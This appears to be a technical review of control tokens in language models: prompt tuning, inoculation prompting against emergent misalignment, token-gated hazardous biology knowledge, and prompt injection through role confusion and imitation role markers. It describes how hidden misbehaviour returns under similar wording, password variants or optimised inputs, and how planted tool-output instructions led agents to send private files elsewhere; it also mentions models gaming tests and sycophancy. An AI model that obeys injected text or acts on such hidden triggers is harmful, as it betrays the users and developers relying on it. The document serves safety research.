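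The two sets of tokens also worked in the same prompt, although they had never been trained together. Using them worked better than giving the model up to 100 examples of each operation.

### What a trained vector can reach

Gemma could already write short answers and the Llama models could already refuse, so the new tokens only had to trigger these behaviours. With the weights frozen, each possible vector e for the new token gives one way of responding, p(y | x, e), and training can only choose among them. If training succeeds, the frozen weights could already produce the behaviour given the right input. Failure is weaker evidence that they could not, because the search may have missed a suitable vector. Berthon and colleagues note that this kind of training is sensitive to the starting value, the number of tokens and the learning rate.

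A trained row can be any vector, so it allows more choices than a written prompt, which has to use existing rows of the embedding matrix. A row of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, about 15 times the size of the program that raised Olmo 3 to 72% on school maths problems. Berthon and colleagues also cite research that packed 1,568 tokens of text into a single vector from which a model could recover them. A vector can therefore carry content that the model never saw in training, as long as the layers can decode it.

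*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical limit on what a prompt can make a frozen model do. It treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which pattern from its training it is seeing. Suppose a model has learned about two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. Evidence in the prompt can move its prediction of heads on the next flip anywhere between 20% and 70%, but reaching 90% would require changing the weights. This limit is only a guide for trained vectors, because they aren't real evidence and a network need not treat them as evidence.

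Berthon and colleagues' digit task may not be a counterexample, although they describe both of its operations as new skills. One of them replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. The frozen model could already add 1 to each digit, and could replace odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0. Doing these in sequence gives the same result, provided that 9 becomes 0. For example, 472 becomes 583, then 101. The model had also been trained to chain operations, so the tokens could have worked by triggering two operations it could already do.

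The other new operation moves every digit one place to the right and the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. No sequence of the seven known operations does this in general, which makes it a better test. The trained tokens still performed it almost perfectly on the kinds of combination used in training. However, the model could already reverse a string of digits, so it had some way to copy digits to new positions, and its pretraining may have included similar shifts. The result extends "already capable" to include new uses of existing mechanisms. Berthon and colleagues say that the target task has to stay reasonably close to the model's pretraining data.

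### Steering a base model

Gemma-3-4B-IT and Mistral 7B Instruct could already follow instructions before a new token was added. An instruction-tuned model responds to "Give me a {token} answer" with an answer, so the token's vector only has to specify what kind. In a base model, the vector would also have to make an answer likely.

Lester and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing this, because their T5 models had no supervised examples in pretraining. These models had been trained to fill gaps in a text, and every training output began with a special gap marker. With that training alone, prompt tuning worked well in only two of the five model sizes. On many tasks the mid-sized models never produced a valid answer, and either copied part of the input or produced nothing. Further training on ordinary text continuation, for a tenth as many steps as pretraining, improved the results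 at every size, though the 11-billion-parameter model did well even without it.

Trained vectors can therefore steer a model that has had no instruction tuning, although smaller models may have tendencies that a vector can't easily override. The SuperGLUE tasks mostly need short answers from a fixed list, which is much narrower than an assistant's general behaviour. Three handwritten rules were enough to make base Llama-2 follow many instructions, so one vector might do the same in a large base model, but none of these experiments tested this.

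A developer could train the "aligned" token this way, using examples of honest and careful answers. Training would fit the vector to whatever distinguishes those examples from the base model's usual text, just as it produced another vector that made Gemma give wrong answers.

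## Tying unwanted behaviour to a token and withholding it

A developer can also train a model to behave badly when a label is present, then leave the label out when people use the model. Korbak and colleagues' "bad" token worked partly like this in pretraining. The fine-tuning version, called inoculation prompting, is meant for training data that mixes good and bad content. For example, answers about extreme sports might combine interesting history with reckless advice. Deleting these answers would lose the history, so the developer keeps them and labels them as reckless.

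### Asking for the behaviour during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the method on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They rewrote the answers to maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught the model to use Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts too. The team then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example and removed it for testing. This time the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals. Wichers and colleagues described the same method in the same month.

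The main safety use is reducing emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three such datasets, which greatly reduced the broad misalignment. The models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code, possibly because the prompt described malice in general.

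Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They cite the company's risk reports.

### Why a missing label can reduce a behaviour

Asking for a behaviour in training makes it rarer afterwards. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less.

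The output gradient rule shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.001. The loss on that word is then 6.9, and the word's output row moves with weight 0.999. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the probability might be 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. Both fall further as the model learns to follow the instruction more reliably. The capital letters still have a low probability, so training continues to teach them.

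On this account, the label must already mean something to the model. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless trigger string did not prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code, and neither did a prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors. In another experiment, they trained a Qwen model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice." and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked for inoculation only after this training. A developer can therefore give a label its meaning first and inoculate with it later, which is the idea behind some of the token methods below.

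A label can also work without any prior meaning. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) summarises an analysis by Riché and Warncke, who found that any fixed pattern in the training prompts can come to trigger whatever the model learned alongside it. Irrelevant patterns reproduced a substantial share of the published effect. This mechanism is less attractive because it can also tie the wanted behaviour to the label.

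The information condition for pretraining labels helps reconcile these findings. A label that is the same on every fine-tuning example carries no information about them, so the meaning it had before fine-tuning matters a great deal. If some examples lack both the label and the bad behaviour, even a previously meaningless label helps the model predict that behaviour.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, add this contrast deliberately. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, sets aside a few clean examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted behaviour. These get varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour, and all other examples get the inoculation prompt. In the main version, clean examples made up 5% of the dataset, and the team repeated them to fill 25% of the training positions.

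In all six combinations of models and traits tested, the unwanted behaviour was rarer without the label than after ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Bad examples mistakenly sorted among the clean ones substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, but clean examples mistakenly placed under the inoculation prompt did little harm.

### Why an English label is a weak lock

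An inoculated model still behaves badly when it receives the label, and anyone can type a label written in English. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on reckless sports advice using stratified inoculation with the label "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." They used this sentence or a close variant as the system prompt and asked general questions unrelated to sport. The model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with about 5% for the original Qwen model.

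A user may be able to trigger the unwanted behaviour without the exact sentence used in training. According to Africa and Holmes, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that sentences built like the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, where the model passes the standard tests, which contain no such cue, but misbehaves in contexts that resemble its training. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that the prompt "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models, although it was not in the training data and did not ask for malice.

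Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways to limit this. The first, backdoor dilution, replaces some of the bad answers under the label with clean ones. Replacing up to half of the bad answers reduced the behaviour under the label roughly in proportion, as one would expect from the frequencies in conditional training.

Their second method adds a password to the label. The training prompt asks for the bad behaviour "only when" a certain word is present, and the training data includes examples with wrong passwords and no bad behaviour. The developer can then delete the password from users' messages. In the team's tests, wrong and altered passwords produced much less of the behaviour than the right one. However, when Africa and Holmes repeated the method with the password "dziew", variants such as "[dziew]" and "DZIEW" partly brought the behaviour back. Filtering out alternative spellings was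 not enough, and on OLMo the "only when" clause worked without any password.

Users can type many strings similar to a password made of ordinary text. A special token can avoid this problem because the program can keep its ID out of users' messages, so several teams have tried special tokens as inoculation labels.

### Marking hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues use a token to control knowledge instead of a general tendency. Their method, Token Inoculation, is for subjects such as virology, where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. A model that learns only to refuse dangerous questions often refuses related harmless ones too.

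In the first stage, the model continues pretraining on biology papers, with the token placed before each sentence that scores as hazardous. In the second stage, it trains on 2,000 questions with hazardous answers. It learns to give the answer when the token comes directly before it, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when the token is absent. The training data also includes about 7,000 ordinary examples. The loss leaves out the token itself, so the model never learns to write it.

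The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's results on multiple-choice questions. The hazardous questions come from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and the virology questions come from a general knowledge test.

| Token | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no token | 79.2% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 0.0% |
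| Server puts it before the answer | 80.4% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| Absent | 10.1% | 86.3% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| User types it, read as one token | 8.2% | 88.8% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| User types it, split into five tokens | 2.3% | 97.3% | 15.7% | 77.7% |

The token restored all the hazardous knowledge when the server supplied it, but not when a user typed it into the question. Fine-tuning had placed the token only at the start of the answer, so the model learned its position too. Splitting the token into ordinary pieces also unlocked nothing, though it made the model refuse most virology questions. In Llama 3.1-8B, a typed token caused refusals on 99.2% of general questions outside science. These refusals don't release dangerous information, but they show that the token can have large effects in positions that training did not cover.

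Teaching the hazardous answers made the refusals more selective. In a separate test, a Qwen model trained with the same ordinary examples and refusals, but without the hazardous answers, got 1.9% of hazardous questions right. Its average on biology, virology and non-science questions also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%. With Token Inoculation, the model got 17.9% of hazardous questions right and averaged 74.2% on the others.

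Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answer it is refusing to give. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training data from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the dangerous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. That supports the argument but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

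Without the marked sentences in pretraining, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell only to 36.9%. After both pretraining and fine-tuning, the token's presence made words such as "Sorry" less likely inside the model and words such as "virus" more likely. After fine-tuning alone, only the refusal words changed much. The marked text apparently gave the token its connection to the subject.

The hazard score is crude. It compares each sentence with two groups of sentences, one containing laboratory terms and the other clinical terms. At the chosen threshold, it marked 40.5% of sentences, including one that only lists the immune cells that control a common virus. The token stands for whatever the labeller marked, as with the toxicity labels in pretraining.

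### Teaching a quarantine token through documents

A token could also get its meaning from documents that explain it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tested this on the 120-billion-parameter base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They wrote documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode, which is marked by a new token. Many of the documents contain a sample conversation with a bad answer, followed by a researcher's note explaining that the mode caused it.

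The team trained the model on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. They then trained it to hold conversations, without any mention of quarantine. Finally, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode.

Without the token, the finished model gave misaligned answers to 21% of new questions about these three subjects, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but had never seen the documents. Across six broader tests, the average rates were 17% and 41%, respectively. The second model had no special token and read the label as ordinary pieces of text, so the label's wording alone did not produce the improvement.

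The method also allowed wanted habits to carry over outside quarantine mode. In some versions of the risky advice, the answers were in German, capitals, verse or Shakespearean English. The models used these styles outside that mode too, though verse and capitals carried over less well than with ordinary inoculation prompting.

Ordinary inoculation prompting was still the better choice in these fine-tuning experiments. It reduced risky advice further, gave similar results on the broader tests, and needed no new documents. Inoculation midtraining did better in one reinforcement learning setup, where the reward was only for dangerous advice. Models trained on the most varied documents stayed near zero misalignment outside quarantine mode in every run, while at least one run with ordinary inoculation failed. When the reward also covered following formatting instructions, ordinary inoculation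 did better.

The results also depended heavily on the set-up:

- **Amount of text:** 10 million tokens of documents had little effect and 300 million worked best. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rate of risky advice rose to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with enough documents, the examples of misbehaviour may have more influence than the statement that it belongs in quarantine.
- **Model size:** The method was not consistently effective in a 30-billion-parameter model. In one with 550 billion, it reduced broad misalignment but not risky advice.
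- **Subject:** Documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking also reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the effect doesn't depend on teaching the model about unsafe behaviour.

The greatest weakness was that plain English prompts could trigger the behaviour without the token. The system prompt "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode." raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. Prompts with "sandbox" and "simulation" raised it to 38% and 43%. Before the risky fine-tuning, none of these prompts had produced any risky advice.

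A likely cause of this is the English around the token. The documents explained the token in ordinary words, and the fine-tuning prompts put it in sentences about modes and environments. Both gave the model other cues to associate with the behaviour. The token's name can't be the cause, because the model received only its ID.

### A trained token as the whole label

Africa and Holmes tried to remove those cues. Their method, neologism inoculation prompting, has three steps:

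1. **Train the token on the frozen model.** The training data comes from about 1,000 pairs of answers to the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without. The model answers questions such as whether an answer contains the new token, or which of two answers contains more of it. Only the token's input and output rows change, which together take up about 20 kilobytes.
2. **Inoculate with the token.** The token's rows stay fixed while LoRA fine-tuning runs on 5,000 examples. In half of them, the token is the entire system prompt and the answer has the unwanted trait. The other half repeats 500 clean examples with varied prompts and no token.
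3. **Remove the token.** The developer deletes its rows before releasing the model to users, so no typed text can produce it.

Training the new vector follows the neologism method, except that the questions about the token replace most of the direct requests. Africa and Holmes tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, with three training runs for each. Their sports answers combined reckless advice with the wanted trait, historical background. In the table, "danger" is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of the sports advice given under prompts that don't ask for anything reckless. The first two columns show how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions when someone typed the English label.

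| Method | Misaligned, Qwen | Misaligned, Gemma | Danger, Qwen | Danger, Gemma | History kept, Qwen | History kept, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2% | 38.7% | 0.887 | 0.769 | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 43.9% | 28.7% | 0.285 | 0.194 | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 32.1% | 19.5% | 0.137 | 0.124 | 96.2% | 77.0% |
| Stratified, with password | 4.0% | 4.6% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 97.0% | 65.5% |
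| Trained token | 0.1% | 5.6% | 0.119 | 0.120 | 98.5% | 89.2% |

On Qwen, the misalignment rate under the typed English label was 32.1% with stratified inoculation and 0.1% with the trained token. Danger without a label was about the same with both methods. On OLMo, the misalignment rates under the typed label were 12.2% and 1.0%, respectively. However, the OLMo models trained with the token lost some of the wanted trait on other subjects. 15% of their medical answers kept the history, compared with 55% after stratified inoculation.

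The method also worked on a dataset about gaming evaluation metrics. On a programming task, where the bad habit was writing code that passes only the given test, it protected Qwen and OLMo but not Gemma. Results on this task depended on the token. Across four tokens trained in the same way for Qwen, the rate of the bad habit in answers without a label ranged from 4% to 14%, and Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to pick the best token in advance.

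It failed on two tasks. One trained the models to agree with the user's proposed answer. Without any label, the Qwen model affirmed wrong answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% with no inoculation and 17.7% with stratified inoculation. Users still couldn't produce the token by typing, but the model was sycophantic without it, so withholding the token couldn't contain the behaviour.

The other failure was on harassment, where the English label was a direct request for a mean and disrespectful reply. The original Qwen already followed this request, scoring 59 out of 100 for harassment. The score was 50 after training with the token and 25 after stratified inoculation. Tying the new behaviour to a token did not remove the model's existing tendency to follow a rude instruction.

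### What untrained tokens could do

To test whether the first step was necessary, Africa and Holmes repeated the method with two untrained tokens. One kept a copy of the row for "thing", which was also the trained token's starting point. The other had a random row of ordinary length.

Typing the English label triggered the unwanted behaviour about as rarely with the copied token as with the trained one. With the copied token, the rate of misaligned sports results was 0.7% on Qwen and 5.0% on Gemma. The fall from 32.1% to 0.1% therefore comes mostly from using something other than an English label, and is little evidence of the value of training the token.

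The copied and trained tokens differed when someone typed something other than the token. On Qwen, typing "thing" into the copied-token model raised its danger score 0.47 above the original model's, almost as much as typing the token itself (0.52), as we would expect from a copied row. The trained token had started from the same row, but after training, typing "thing" no longer brought the behaviour back.

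The random row had no matching word, yet on Qwen the single letter "z" raised danger by 0.27. Africa and Holmes found a likely reason in the model's hidden states. A typical typed token, used alone as a system prompt, reproduced 45–98% of the change caused by the random token, but only 12–40% of the change caused by the trained token. The models with untrained tokens had apparently learned to respond largely to the prompt being one token long.

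An untrained token therefore doesn't reliably isolate a behaviour, though the result varied by model. On the sports task, the random token worked nearly as well as the trained one on Gemma. On the programming task, every model showed 4 to 11 times as much of the bad habit with the random token as with the trained one, even with no label in the prompt.

These controls also suggest that much of inoculation's effect probably comes from the contrast between labelled and clean examples. On the frozen Gemma model, the English label made reckless answers far more likely, but the trained token did not make them any more likely. If inoculation depended only on making the behaviour less surprising, the token should have failed on Gemma, but it still worked.

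The token's meaning in words seems to matter little. Qwen's synonyms for the token included some relevant words, such as "risky" and "careless", but Gemma's most common answer was "understand". Starting the token from the row for "dangerous" instead of "thing" made the result worse. The English label then produced misaligned answers 23% of the time on Gemma, probably because the new token stayed too close to words that users can type.

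### Hiding and deleting

Inoculation hides a behaviour without removing it. When Africa and Holmes put the token's rows back into their finished sports models, the reckless advice returned. Gradient routing is meant to remove the behaviour. During fine-tuning, harmful examples change only one set of added weights, while clean examples change both that set and another. The developer then deletes the first set.

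Africa and Holmes compared their token with GRAFT, a version of gradient routing by Ward and colleagues (2026). They used the same examples for both methods and labelled the harmful ones for GRAFT. Across four main tasks and three models, the models trained with GRAFT showed less of the unwanted behaviour than those trained with the token in 11 of 12 cases. On the sports task, the GRAFT models gave no misaligned answers under the typed English label.

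The deletion often removed wanted behaviour too, because the models had also learned the historical background from the harmful examples. On sports, Gemma kept the history in 13% of answers with GRAFT and 89% with the token, while OLMo kept it in 76% with GRAFT and 49% with the token. GRAFT also failed in 3 of 11 further cases. It was designed for data in which some harmful examples go unnoticed, which this comparison did not test.

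A developer may prefer to hide some knowledge rather than delete it. A laboratory might want vetted researchers to get answers about viruses that the public can't, and Token Inoculation lets one model serve both groups. Attempts at deletion can also leave hazardous detail behind. When Lee and colleagues used an unlearning method on Qwen and asked it open-ended questions, 91% of its answers to the hazardous questions were wrong. But at least one of three language-model judges found usable hazardous detail in 14% of its responses, compared with 7% for Token Inoculation.

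There is less reason to keep a general tendency towards malice or reckless advice. If it is only hidden, the developer has to show that no ordinary prompt will trigger it, and a finite set of tests can't establish that. Africa and Holmes first reported that none of 21 typed prompts raised the average danger score on sports or finance more than 0.02 above the original model's. They later counted only dangerous answers that a beginner might believe, and found that asking Gemma to play an adrenaline coach who thinks safety rules ruin extreme sports raised the rate of such answers by 37 percentage points. Inputs optimised by computer also recovered part of the behaviour in some models.

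Conditional misalignment is easy to miss because a test without the right cue gives a good score whether the behaviour is absent or hidden. Developers who inoculate a model therefore need to test it with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training label.

Both token methods also assume that the developer controls the server. Anyone who has the model's weights and the token's rows can put the token back. Someone with only the weights can still try to undo the fine-tuning, so withholding the token offers little protection once the weights are public.

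## When the surrounding text outweighs the control token

A model predicts from everything in its context, so ordinary sentences could bring out behaviour that inoculation had tied to a token. For the same reason, a control token can lose its influence even when it is present, if the words around it are evidence for different behaviour.

### How twenty words can outweigh a token

Castillo and colleagues, who derived 844 pretraining labels from another model's internal activity, give the example of a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Let f be the source of a text and x the next token. As in the earlier formula for kinds of text, a model that isn't given the source predicts

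p(x | context) = Σ_f p(x | context, f) · p(f | context)

The last factor is the probability of each source given the text so far, so anyone who writes part of the context can change it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the probability that the source is Reddit, which shifts the prediction toward Reddit text.

A control token raises p(f | context) for one kind of text. Suppose that in training, 99% of the text after the token "good" was polite and 1% was rude. The token alone then sets the odds at 99 to 1 for polite text. Now suppose twenty words follow, each 1.5 times as likely in rude text as in polite text. If each word counts as independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of rude text by 1.5 every time:

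1.5^20 / 99 ≈ 3,325 / 99 ≈ 34

The odds are now about 34 to 1 that the text is rude, despite the token, although no single word was strong evidence. Rude text becomes more likely than polite text at the twelfth word. If "liar" has a probability of 1% in polite text and 30% in rude text, as in the earlier example, its probability rises from 1.3% after the token alone to about 29% after the twenty words.

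If rude text had never followed "good" in training, an ideal predictor would assign it zero probability after "good", however much other text surrounded the token. But real labels contain errors. In the earlier classifier example, 855 of the 875 sentences marked "good" were not toxic, so the odds that a sentence with that label is not toxic are only about 43 to 1.

Real models depart from this calculation in several ways. Words in a text are not independent, since someone who has written one insult is likely to write another, so the second adds less information. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the evidence from examples in a prompt grows more slowly than their number. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the log-odds of a hypothesis after N pieces of context are

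b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the value of the evidence diminishes. The calculation above uses b = −log 99, γ = log 1.5 and α = 0. The table compares it with α = 0.3, chosen only for illustration.

| Words after the token | Odds if every word counts fully | Odds with α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 for the token | 99 to 1 for the token |
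| 10 | 1.7 to 1 for | 13 to 1 for |
| 20 | 34 to 1 against | 3.6 to 1 for |
| 50 | 6.4 million to 1 against | 5.3 to 1 against |

Diminishing returns delay the change without preventing it. Both papers fitted their curves to models learning from a prompt, not to control tokens, so the numbers for a control token could be quite different. *Belief Dynamics* also found that a steering vector shifts the curve, so the model needs fewer examples to adopt a concept the vector favours and more to adopt one it opposes. A long enough context can still outweigh a steering vector of fixed strength.

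The model's own output also becomes part of the context, so each rude word the model writes makes another more likely.

A language model departs from Bayes' rule mainly because it isn't built to apply it. The model learns whatever use of the control token lowers its training loss, so when the token conflicts with the surrounding text, its behaviour may depend on patterns it learned from examples where the two didn't conflict.

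### Role markers and writing style

The best evidence on such conflicts concerns role markers, the control tokens that separate system, user, assistant and tool text. A model is supposed to follow a user's instructions but treat a webpage fetched by a tool only as information. Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions hidden in such material.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how four open models represent roles internally. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to identify the role from the model's hidden states. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the difference made by the markers.

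The team then applied the probe to text with a recognisable style. In a conversation about gardening, the reasoning passages of gpt-oss-20b scored on average 85% for the reasoning role with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. In a larger test on 200 real conversations, the team put tool markers around text written in the style of a user's message. The text still scored 76–88% as user text in the four models, and never more than 20% as tool text.

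The scores also predicted what the models did. In 1,000 tests, an agent had to summarise a webpage that contained an instruction to send a private file elsewhere. The agent obeyed in 2% of tests in the group where the instruction scored lowest as user text, and in 70% of tests in the group where it scored highest.

The score for the system role also fell steadily with distance from the start of the context, and adding system markers further in did not raise it. Ye and colleagues suggest this is why system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

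They conclude that a model can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role. This conclusion goes further than the probe results, which show that style and markers affect the same direction in the hidden states. A model might also record the markers in a way the probe doesn't detect.

### Content and layout as rival cues

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that style is only part of the explanation. They gave models a conversation, picked a few words that occurred in it once, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. One version had misleading content, with a single message containing the text of several messages. The other had a misleading layout, with messages made of random web text that included imitation role markers, which the tokenizer encoded as ordinary tokens.

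Models differed in which cue misled them. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed with imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with the content. Qwen3.5-27B failed completely at both.

The task is easy, since a model only has to find the latest genuine marker and read the role next to it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer with two layers can do this. They attribute the failures to the training data, where style, layout and genuine markers nearly always indicate the same role, so a model can rely on any of the three and predict almost equally well. Pretraining labels are subject to the same condition, since a label teaches a model little if the text already reveals it.

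In a test that combined misleading content and layout, most agents carried out an instruction planted in a tool's output over 95% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time. The researchers drew both the users' requests and the planted instructions from the same pool of everyday errands, such as forwarding an email, so these rates measure mistakes about who was speaking, not willingness to do harm. The researchers also didn't filter the text entering the tool's output, and a real service could remove some of it.

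### The same claim under different roles

Role markers can still have a large effect when the text doesn't point to a different role. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning. They kept the tasks where the model carried on without correcting the claim, then asked it to check its work. In some conditions, they also presented an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's response or an entry in the system's memory.

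The team tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. In ten combinations, at least one outside role significantly increased how often the model explicitly called the claim wrong. The largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the models already flagged most errors without a change of role.

A further test separated the effect of the role from the effect of merely setting the claim apart. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B on maths problems.

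| Wrapper around the claim | Errors explicitly flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Brackets | 33.3% |
| The prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| Neutral tags, no role | 40.0% |
| Memory tags in a system message | 70.0% |

Setting the claim apart accounted for up to 23 points of the increase, and the system role with its memory label added another 30. A nonsense label in the system role worked less well than "memory", so the word's ordinary meaning contributed to the effect. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points, which could be chance.

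Flagging an error did not necessarily improve the answer. The models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. The accuracy of final answers changed by up to 17 points, but the changes were not statistically significant. With 30 tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Text in the prompt could still override the role. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from the memory entry 3.3% of the time on problems it had previously solved. The rate rose to 70% when the prompt included an instruction to treat the memory as true without checking.

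The order of messages can matter as much as their roles. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared an operator's instruction in a real system or developer message with the same instruction as labelled text in a user message. When the instruction came last, gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time in the developer message and 54–63% of the time as labelled text. When it came first in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed it less often in a real system or developer message than as labelled text. One likely reason is that chat templates put tool descriptions into the system or developer message, so the real role also changed the text next to the instruction.

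### Repairs within a single stream of text

One fix is to train models on conflicts between roles. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained models to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool output. StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) puts instructions and data in separate parts of a structured query and tunes the model to follow only the instruction part.

Such training may replace one unreliable cue with another. Edelman and colleagues showed this in a two-layer transformer trained on artificial conversations. After instruction tuning, the model relied on the content of messages and ignored imitation role markers. Further training on examples with misleading content taught it to resist them, but it began attending to the nearest thing that looked like a role marker, whether genuine or not. An attack that combined both cues worked nearly as well as before.

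Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B gave a similar result. Training against misleading content worked on new examples of misleading content, but it raised accuracy with imitation markers to at most 36.2%, and didn't raise it at all when the markers imitated Qwen's own format. Training against imitation markers didn't help with misleading content. A developer would therefore have to train on every kind of conflict they want the model to handle, and could still miss some.

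ASIDE (Zverev and colleagues, 2026) marks the difference between instructions and data on every token instead of only at the start of a message. It applies an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation, to the input embeddings of data, so the same word has one vector in an instruction and another in a document. The transformation preserves lengths and angles, so words within the data keep the same relations. Other designs add a role vector to every token. Edelman and colleagues note that papers on several designs of this kind report better resistance to prompt injection but don't test imitation markers.

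A program can also check for role mistakes without changing the model, because it has a record of each message's true role. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on conversations made of random tokens to distinguish tool output from other text. If a probe classifies part of a tool's output as another role, the program can flag it. This method separated clean conversations from successful role imitations almost perfectly, but it can't detect an injection that works without imitating a role.

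### A separate channel for control

All these designs still pass control signals and text through the same stream. Castillo and colleagues separated the two from the start of pretraining in Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, models with about 3 billion and 400 million parameters.

Each model has a decoder and an encoder of equal depth and width. The decoder reads and writes text like an ordinary language model. The encoder reads only control features, which describe the next stretch of text. Every decoder layer can take information from the encoder through cross-attention, but the encoder takes none from the decoder, so a sentence in the prompt can't alter the encoder's vectors for a given set of features.

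The features come from a sparse autoencoder that splits the hidden states of Google's Gemma-3-4B into 65,536 features. The team removed very rare and very common ones and had a language model discard those without a clear, consistent meaning, which left 16,261. They then merged features with similar descriptions and selected the groups that best covered the corpus. This gave Mancelle-3B 844 control units, which together represent 7,208 of the original features.

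For pretraining, the team cut documents into segments of about 256 tokens. They computed each segment's active units from the segment itself, then gave the encoder up to 48 active and up to 48 inactive units. An inactive unit indicates what the text will not contain. They also cut the documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. At these joins, the control features matched the actual continuation while the earlier text suggested a different one, which gave the model practice with a conflict that is rare in ordinary labelled text.

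A user can't compute features from text that doesn't exist yet, so the model also learns to predict them. The total training loss is

loss = next-token loss + 0.1 × feature-prediction loss

where the second term measures how well the decoder predicts which units will be active in the next segment. During generation, the model predicts features for each new segment and passes them to the encoder. To steer it, the user blends in other features, taken either from examples of a concept or from a one-sentence description.

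The text can still affect the control channel indirectly, because the prompt affects the predicted features and the steering only adjusts those predictions. Castillo and colleagues accept that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect such an attack to require access to the model's internals.

### How well the control held

The team measured Mancelle's steering with the 0-to-2 concept score from *AxBench*. They then tried to remove the concept without spoiling the reply by adding text to the user's request. In a prompt search, another model proposed up to eight additions for each concept. In a stronger test, the team used reinforcement learning to train a small attacking model to write the additions. The strongest attack required access to the model because it added four trained vectors, like those in prompt tuning.

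The table compares Mancelle-3B with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which received the concept in its prompt, and with two tuned versions of Pythia-2.8B. The fifth column shows how many concepts the trained attacker largely removed, out of those clearly present before the attack.

| Model and method of control | Score before attack | After prompt search | Share kept | Removed by trained attacker | Score after trained vectors |
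|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 1.06 |
| Mancelle-3B, features from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, concept in prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 0.56 |
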